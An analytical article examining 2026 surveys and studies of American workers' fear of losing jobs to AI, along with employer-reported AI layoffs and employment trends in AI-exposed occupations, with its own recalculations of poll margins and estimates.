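In February, 18% of employees thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. O'Brien and Sanders give the 2025 figure as 15%. The three-point rise is too large to be chance, because the margin of error on the change is about ±1.0 point if everyone in both surveys answered the question, and about ±1.5 points if only 10,000 people did each time.

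Most of the 18% answered "somewhat likely". *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) finds that in most of Gallup's surveys only 3% to 4% of workers answered "very likely". The question also covers more than AI, so a warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace him counts the same as a translator who expects a chatbot to replace her.

In organizations that had adopted AI, 23% of employees expected to lose their job to technology. Kemp gives no figure for everyone else, but 41% of employees worked in AI-adopting organizations, so it can be calculated:

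(18 − 0.41 × 23) ÷ 0.59 = 14.5%.

Because of rounding, the true figure could be between 13% and 16%. "Everyone else" includes the one in five employees who didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI.

The spread of AI to more employers explains very little of the rise in this fear since 2025. The share of employees in organizations that have adopted AI grew by four percentage points between August 2025 and February 2026. If fear in each group is held at its February level, that growth would have added only about a third of a point to the national figure.

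### Expecting to lose a job and worrying about it

In September, Gallup published a higher figure from a different survey. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. According to a Malaysian news report, *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (Astro Awani, 2026), this was the highest figure since Gallup began asking in 2017, when 13% were worried.

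This figure comes from Gallup's yearly telephone poll on work and education, not from the quarterly web survey. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults between August 3 and 24, of whom 507 had jobs. It reports a margin of error of up to ±6 points for those with jobs.

The poll's question is also different. It covers whether people are worried that technology will make their job obsolete. In the wording that Gallup (2023) published for an earlier round, interviewers read out this and several other possible events, such as a pay cut or a layoff, and asked whether people were "worried or not worried" about each happening to them "in the near future".

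People can worry about losing their jobs without expecting to. An accountant with a large mortgage may think there is a one in ten chance that software will replace her. She could truthfully tell one survey that this is unlikely and the other that she is worried. A colleague who plans to retire in four years may expect his job to disappear and not mind. Because losing a job seriously harms most people, the accountant's position is probably more common, which would make the share who worry about losing their jobs larger than the share who expect to.

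The number of answer choices also matters, because someone who is slightly worried and can only choose "worried" or "not worried" may well choose "worried". Some of the nine-point gap between 27% and 18% could also be growth in worry between February and August. But the 2025 figures differed too, at 20% and 15%, so the difference between the questions probably explains much of the gap.

The seven-point rise since 2025 is weak evidence on its own that worry increased, because the margin of error on the change is roughly ±7 points if the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 one. The 2023 figure was 22%, so the 2025 poll may have happened to include too few worried people. The 14-point increase since 2017 is much too large to be due to chance.

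Both surveys found more fear than a year earlier, even though they used different questions and one was conducted by telephone and the other on the web. Together they are stronger evidence of a recent increase than either is alone. Workers have very likely become more afraid of losing their jobs to technology, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with a fifth of those aged 45 and over. The difference by education was small, with 29% of college graduates and 25% of other workers worried. Astro Awani gives 2017 figures of 15% for graduates and 10% for other workers, but these are probably swapped, because Gallup wrote in 2023 that workers without a degree had previously been much more concerned. If so, worry has risen by 19 points among graduates and 10 among other workers since 2017. A faster rise among graduates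 would make sense, since chatbots are better at office work than earlier automation was.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about losing their own. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters from March 20 to 23, 2026, 59% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 7% expected it to create more. But 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about losing their own job in that time.

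The other 31% were concerned, a larger share than in either of Gallup's surveys. The share had not changed since November, though that is a short time in which to detect a trend.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost the same split in the same month. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, while 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned about their own jobs, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*.

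Pessimism about jobs in general has also grown. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share who thought so rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% among people under 30, and from 58% to 63% among people aged 65 and over.

These beliefs are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created one new job for every twenty that exist now, everyone who had predicted a net loss would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who had expected to keep their jobs. Some workers may still be too confident about their own prospects, but the polls can't show how many.

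Small changes in wording can produce much higher figures. In Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 49% of workers earning less than $50,000 thought they "could" lose their job to AI. People who think this is possible but very unlikely can agree, so the 49% doesn't show that low-paid workers are almost three times as afraid as employees in general.

| Survey | Date | Answer about own job | Share |
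|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup workforce survey | February 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to be eliminated by technology within five years | 18% |
| Gallup telephone poll | August 2026 | Worried that technology will make it obsolete | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about AI's effect on it | 30% |
| Fox News, employed voters | March 2026 | Concerned about losing it within five years | 31% |
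| Axios, workers earning under $50,000 | Published January 2026 | Could lose it to AI | 49% |

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. This is the mean estimate, not the share of workers who expect to lose their job. A minority who gave high numbers pulled the average up. More than half of the workers who didn't use AI at work, and 40% of those who did, put the chance below 5%.

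### Why frequent users are more afraid

Evidence from Gallup's panel suggests that people do not become less afraid of AI as they get used to it. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, compares frequent and infrequent users in four surveys from 2023 to early 2026. In most of them, frequent users were more than twice as likely to think they would very likely lose their job to technology within five years.

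The gap looks less dramatic in percentage points than as a ratio. It was widest in 2024, at 6.7 points. Only 3% to 4% of all workers usually gave this answer, so roughly one in ten frequent users must have given it that year.

The estimate is less certain when it includes people who answered "somewhat likely". Makridis estimates that frequent AI users are 3 to 12.9 percentage points more likely to expect to lose their job, depending on what else he takes into account.

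Even the highest of these estimates would explain less than half of the three-point national increase in fear. Frequent use rose by nine points between May 2025 and February 2026. If using AI frequently made people 12.9 points more likely to expect to lose their job, this would have added about 1.2 points to the national figure. Many workers must therefore have become more afraid without using AI more than before.

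Frequent users may be more afraid because they have seen what AI can do. Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in northern Virginia, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for elderly and vulnerable patients. He told O'Brien and Sanders that he believes it could soon replace him, although he knows that human contact matters in his work. His backup plan is a business that accompanies patients from one medical appointment to another, which he thinks will be safe from robots for another 10 or 15 years.

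Hartley and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. They surveyed about 25,100 workers from a commercial panel in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. Workers who used generative AI for their job estimated a 25% chance of losing that job to AI within two years, compared with 18% for other workers. Among users, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. That held when they compared people of similar age, sex, race and education in the same broad occupational group.

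What people used AI for mattered as well. Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half:

| Use of generative AI at work | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34% | 49% |
| Critical thinking | 23% | 24% |
| Technology design | 19% | 13% |
| Programming | 17% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 14% | 10% |

The researchers suggest that people who use AI to draft text see it as an aid, while those who watch it write code or design systems see it doing the central part of their job. This is plausible, but people in the two groups probably also have different jobs. A programmer may have reasons to worry that a sales manager does not, regardless of what either has seen AI do.

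The link between hours of AI use and perceived risk is also weak. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which by this estimate would add only 1.6 points to the perceived risk. The seven-point gap between users and other workers would require about 22 hours a week. The first few hours may have a larger effect than later ones, but other differences between the two groups probably account for much of the gap.

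One such difference is the kind of work they do. People whose tasks AI can do well have more reason both to use it and to fear it. Makridis finds more fear in occupations with high exposure scores, and the gap between them and other occupations began to widen in early 2026. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in the more exposed occupations estimated a 21% chance of losing their job to AI, compared with 16% in the less exposed ones.

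Comparing people within broad occupational groups removes only part of this effect. "Legal occupations", for example, includes both judges and paralegals. A paralegal who spends her day summarizing documents will probably use AI more than a judge and has more reason to think it could replace her.

Employees in AI-adopting organizations are more likely to report that their employer is cutting staff. These cuts could also make them fear for their jobs, even if the cuts have nothing to do with AI.

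Frequent use doesn't seem to explain all the extra fear in these organizations. About half of their employees use AI frequently, compared with perhaps 13% of everyone else. Multiplying that difference by Makridis's range of 3 to 12.9 points gives between one and five points of extra fear, but the actual gap is about 8.5 points. The rest presumably reflects what these employers do or the kinds of jobs they offer.

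Fear of losing a job to AI could also lead employees to use it, and none of these comparisons can rule that out. An employee who thinks AI threatens her job may decide to learn it before her colleagues do.

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the American think tank EIG, found that workers who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to be concerned about its effect on their own careers. This conflicts with Hartley and colleagues, who found more fear among users, and less directly with Makridis, whose main comparison is between frequent and infrequent users. Non-users may fear falling behind colleagues who use AI, which could hurt their careers even if they keep their jobs. James and Pendell report that laid-off workers are more likely than current employees to be non-users, so this fear may have some basis.

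The type of job and the employer probably explain more of the difference than the experience of using AI does. But that experience seems to have some effect, and there is little sign that it reassures people.

### Whether managers can reduce the fear

Makridis finds that employees who strongly agree that they feel respected at work, or that their organization cares about their wellbeing, are about six or seven percentage points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology.

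Makridis then looks at whether good treatment weakens the link between frequent AI use and fear of losing one's job. He estimates that the gap in fear between frequent users and everyone else is 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who give the highest rating for respect. Suppose that, among workers who give lower ratings, 25% of frequent users and 15% of everyone else expect to lose their job, a gap of 10 points. The gap among workers who give the highest rating would then be 3.2 points.

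He gives the reduction for feeling cared for as 11.1 points in his Gallup article, but as "up to 9.0" in the paper's abstract. He may have used different versions of the analysis. Either figure would be a large reduction, because his highest estimate of the whole gap is 12.9 points.

The 6.8-point reduction would matter less nationally than Makridis implies. He calls it a large share of the roughly 19% of workers who, by his estimate, expected in early 2026 to lose their job. But it applies only to frequent users, who were 28% of employees. He reports that management makes little difference to infrequent users. If the same is true of non-users, and every frequent user went from feeling less than fully respected to feeling fully respected, national fear would fall by about 1.9 points (0.28 × 6.8). Many frequent users presumably feel respected already, so the realistic effect is smaller.

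Managers can probably help ease this fear. An employee who isn't told why the company bought an AI tool may assume that it wants to cut staff. Her manager can correct that assumption by truthfully explaining which parts of her job will stay the same. If the company does plan to replace her, reassurance would make her less afraid, but her job would still be at risk.

The results for frequent users come from following the same people over time, so they are not simply due to cheerful people rating their managers highly and worrying less. But a worker who hears that her department may close could start to feel both less respected and more afraid. The news would then have caused both changes, and better treatment alone might not have prevented the fear.

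### What happens when the same person becomes afraid

Makridis also compares the same workers' answers at times when they expected to lose their job and at times when they did not.

| Measure | Change when the worker thinks job loss is at least somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| Employee engagement | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
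| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average. If engagement scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the workforce to a score higher than about 42% of workers. This is a noticeable change, but too small to make an enthusiastic employee miserable.

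As in Makridis's analysis of AI strategy, following the same people removes the effect of lasting differences between them. For example, someone who always expects to lose his job and always dislikes it does not affect the result.

The method can't remove the effect of things that change at the same time as the fear. A new boss, a poor performance review or a round of layoffs could make a worker both more afraid and less engaged. Disengagement could also come first, if a worker who has lost interest in her job starts to think the company could manage without her. A bad day could also affect both answers, since people give them in the same survey.

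Makridis's article presents the results as evidence that fear harms employers, which is a stronger claim than they support. Older research on job insecurity makes this interpretation more believable, though he notes that most of it compares different workers. Some chief executives reportedly link layoffs to AI partly to motivate the remaining staff to adopt it. Responding to these reports in Fortune (2026), De Witte argues that the evidence shows the opposite: "Insecurity leads to lower performance." Makridis's results fit that view, but he measured how workers felt about their jobs, not how well they did them.

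## Staffing changes and layoffs

In February, Gallup asked employees whether their employer was expanding its workforce, reducing it or keeping it about the same size. Kemp compares the answers of employees at organizations that have adopted AI with those of employees at organizations that haven't. In the table, the balance is the share of employees reporting expansion minus the share reporting reduction.

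| Employer | Expanding | Reducing | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes, with AI | 34% | 23% | +11 |
| All sizes, without AI | 28% | 16% | +12 |
| 10,000 or more employees, with AI | 30% | 33% | −3 |
| 10,000 or more employees, without AI | 36% | 23% | +13 |

Across employers of all sizes, the balance between reported staff increases and reductions is almost the same at organizations that have adopted AI as at those that haven't. However, more employees of AI-adopting organizations report either an increase or a reduction (57%, compared with 44% at organizations that haven't adopted AI).

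At the largest AI-adopting employers, those with at least 10,000 staff, reports of cuts by contrast outnumbered reports of growth by 3 points. Kemp doesn't give the number of respondents, but if 30% of employees in AI-adopting organizations work for one of this size, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so it is unclear whether cuts are really reported more often than growth. The 16-point gap between large employers with and without AI is much too big to be chance.

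If AI-adopting organizations have a balance of −3 at the largest employers and +11 overall, the balance at smaller adopters must be well above +11. Assuming the largest employers again make up 30% of the total, it would be about +17, compared with about +12 at smaller employers without AI. Outside the largest employers, then, AI adoption is associated with somewhat more growth.

Kemp also reports that 27% of employees in AI-adopting organizations had seen a lot of disruptive change at work over the previous year, compared with 17% in organizations without AI. He thinks this is closely tied to the staffing changes. That may be right, but a new computer system, a merger or a move to another building can disrupt a workplace without anyone losing a job.

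### Why AI may not have caused the changes

Organizations that adopt AI differ from others in ways that affect staffing. Technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI and have announced more job cuts in 2026 than any other industry, but some of those cuts may have nothing to do with AI. A fast-growing company may also both buy AI tools and hire people because it has money to invest.

Size matters even among employers with at least 10,000 staff. A company with 300,000 employees nearly always has a department that is shrinking, and is probably more likely than one with 12,000 to have adopted AI. Its layoffs also count many times in Gallup's results, because every employee who has heard about them can report them.

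Federal job cuts are another possible explanation, but there are too few federal workers for the cuts to explain much. James and Pendell report that nearly 38% of federal workers say their employer is letting people go. Even if federal workers made up a tenth of employees at large AI-adopting employers, leaving them out would lower the 33% who report reductions by less than a percentage point.

Gallup's questions also don't establish whether AI adoption or staff cuts came first. A company that has cut its staff may turn to AI to help the remaining employees cope. The national trend gives little support to the idea that AI is driving the cuts. The share of employees reporting reductions nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, to about 21%, and throughout that period most employees didn't use AI at work. The share was still about 21% in the first quarter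 of 2026, although AI use had kept rising.

Kemp's figures imply that about 19% of employees nationally reported reductions and 30% reported expansion, lower than the 21% and 34% that James and Pendell give. The figures probably differ because James and Pendell leave out employees who said they didn't know. If a tenth of employees gave that answer, the two sets of figures agree.

### The reasons laid-off workers give

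James and Pendell also analyzed people who had been laid off and were still out of work. There were 660 of them, according to *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review.

Gallup asked people who had been laid off to describe the main reason in their own words, and 1% (about seven people) named AI or automation. The most common reasons were restructuring (15%), cost-cutting (11%) and economic conditions (11%), according to 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm.

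The 1% figure reliably shows how often laid-off workers blame AI, but it is a poor measure of how often AI contributed, because workers know only what their employer told them or what they could work out. James and Pendell warn that restructuring and cost-cutting may reflect AI's influence on decisions even when nobody mentioned it to the employee. If AI were behind every layoff that workers attributed to restructuring or cost-cutting, its share would be 27%, but there is no reason to think it was behind all of them.

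James and Pendell write that 6% of unemployed adults were out of work because of a layoff. "Unemployed" here probably means anyone without a job, which would explain why the figure seems very low. If 660 people are 6% of the group, the whole group is about 11,000 people, nearly half the number of employees in the survey. Most of them must be retired, studying or otherwise not looking for work.

### Does avoiding AI raise the risk of a layoff?

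Among the laid-off workers, 62% had been non-users of AI in their last job, compared with 50% of current employees, and 22% had been frequent users, compared with 28%. James and Pendell conclude that non-users "appear to have been more vulnerable in the job market."

This comparison is flawed because the two groups are describing their AI use at different times. Someone who lost her job in March 2025 reports how much she used AI before then, when far fewer people used it, while a current employee reports how much he uses it now.

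Gallup's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Of the laid-off workers, 80% had lost their jobs in the past year, another 11% in the year before, and the rest earlier. Suppose each of them was exactly as likely to use AI as the average employee at the time of the layoff:

| | Employees, February 2026 | Laid-off workers, expected from timing alone | Laid-off workers, reported |
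|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 50% | 57–60% | 62% |
| Frequent users | 28% | 21–23% | 22% |

The ranges depend on whether the past year's layoffs were spread evenly or came mostly in the second half of the year. In both cases, timing accounts for all of the difference in frequent use and more than half of the difference in non-use. The remaining two to five points of difference in non-use are within the margin of error for a group of 660.

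James and Pendell say that the pattern holds after they account for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff. That should remove the problem, but they don't explain how they did it. Current employees have no layoff date, so a model that includes them can't adjust for it in the usual way. James and Pendell also don't report how large the 12-point gap is after the adjustment.

The Spokesman-Review reports that technology workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18% predicted probability of having been laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly. The gap was smaller in other industries.

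Only 13% of the 660 laid-off workers, or about 86 people, came from technology. If roughly 30% of technology workers use AI less than monthly, the probabilities imply that about 48 of the 86 were in that group and 38 were not. Because these numbers are small and Gallup's sample needs heavy weighting, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to more than five. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, but "triple the risk" is much too precise.

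The probabilities also look too high. Technology workers are 6% of current employees, or about 1,420 people in the survey. Adding the 86 who were laid off gives a layoff rate of just under 6% for the whole industry, but averaging the two groups' probabilities of 18% and 6% in the proportions above gives nearly 10%. The difference could come from weighting or from the ages and education levels for which Gallup calculated the probabilities. The comparison between the two groups is therefore more useful than either percentage, and neither percentage forecasts anyone's chance of losing a job next year.

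Timing could also affect this result if Gallup's adjustment didn't fully account for it. For example, if 40% of technology workers used AI less than monthly when the layoffs happened and 27% did by February, infrequent users would appear about 1.7 times as likely to have lost their jobs even if AI use had no effect on layoffs.

Another problem is that Gallup counted people as laid off only if they were still out of work. Someone who lost a programming job in October and found another in December counts as an employee. The Spokesman-Review notes that employers already screen applicants for their ability to use AI, so regular AI users may find new jobs faster. Gallup's "layoff risk" therefore combines the chance of losing a job with the chance of not having found another.

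Gallup also didn't adjust for people's jobs or how well they did them. If a technology company lays off recruiters because it has stopped hiring, it is cutting people who use AI less than programmers do, regardless of its view of AI. Good employees may also be more eager to try new tools and less likely to lose their jobs.

Gallup also did not adjust for remote work, which may well have made the link between low AI use and layoffs look weaker. A quarter of the laid-off workers had been fully remote, compared with 13% of current employees, and people whose jobs can be done remotely use AI more than others.

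Gallup researchers James and Pendell say the gap may reflect differences in skills, type of role or other things they didn't measure. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace research, told Bloomberg that frequent users may get more done, or that employers may be tracking how often people use AI. He thinks such tracking is a mistake because employees will overuse the tools to look good. Using AI well plausibly protects some technology workers, but these data can't show that starting to use a chatbot once a month would make an employee's job safer.

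### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Employers blame AI for layoffs far more often than laid-off workers do, at least in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts for the first 11 months of 2026. Employers attributed 142,393 of these, or 21%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures.

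In Gallup's survey, 1% of laid-off workers attributed their layoff to AI, while employers cited it for about 40% of the cuts they announced in May. The Spokesman-Review describes this as a disconnect between workers and executives, but most of the gap disappears when all layoffs are counted. Announced cuts are a small part of the total, since most employers lay people off without announcing it publicly. James and Pendell cite government figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. Announced AI cuts average about 13,000 a month, which is 0.7% of that number and close to Gallup's 1%.

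The announcements also vary widely from month to month. AI accounted for about 40% of announced cuts in May, no more than 3% in October and 28% in November. One large company can cause such a jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. Many of the jobs counted in November will therefore exist for years, and the company could still change its plans.

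Companies may also prefer to blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, though some may avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). AI-related cuts were up 160% from the first 11 months of 2025, but announced cuts of all kinds were down 41%.

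The Census Bureau asked businesses about job cuts among its detailed AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI had reduced employment in 2% of firms. If the 2% refers to firms that use AI, rather than all firms, that would be about 0.4% of American businesses. John Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that the figure was also 2% among large firms, so the survey provides no evidence that AI explains the negative balance Gallup found at the largest employers.

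Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help with tasks that people still do. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Job cuts were more common where a firm used AI in many parts of the business and invested heavily in it. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, use by individual workers had no significant link to cuts. This suggests that Gallup's "AI-adopting organizations" are a very mixed group, ranging from companies that have bought a few chatbot subscriptions to those that have reorganized around AI.

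Haltiwanger is cautious about how long the 2% figure will hold, because AI is spreading quickly and firms are still working out how to use it. The question also wouldn't detect a company that quietly stops hiring.

Asking workers directly gives a higher figure than Gallup's. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. That would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times the number of AI-related cuts employers have announced over the same period. Some employers surely don't announce such cuts, but people are also more likely to name AI when the question suggests it. About 9% of the workers said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance.

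### Employment in jobs exposed to AI

Researchers can compare employment in occupations that AI could affect a lot with employment in other occupations, without relying on anyone's explanation for staffing changes. The best-known study to do this uses ADP payroll records covering millions of workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports no widespread job losses linked to AI, but a growing employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

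Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

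The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people losing or leaving their jobs. Gallup's analysis of layoffs would miss this almost completely, because a graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer has no layoff to explain or employer to describe.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and account for rising interest rates and remote work, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

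Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall as interest rates rose in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper by Tucker (2026), estimates that interest rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed firms.

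Evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms, partly because fewer contracts were ending. In the United States, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), a note on the San Francisco Fed's website, finds no significant overall effect on job postings so far. It suggests that if firms have sharply reduced postings for some occupations, they have increased them for others.

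Claims for unemployment benefits are a better test for layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. That fits Gallup's finding that technology workers are overrepresented among people who were laid off, though technology companies also had other reasons to cut staff after 2022.

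Studies of new graduates appear to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), from the Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among graduates with the majors most exposed to AI.

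Both findings can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main result covers all recent graduates, and a fall among computer science graduates can be hidden by an average that includes nursing and teaching. Unemployment figures also leave out part of the harm, since a programming graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. The Census Bureau study attributes some of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying industries.
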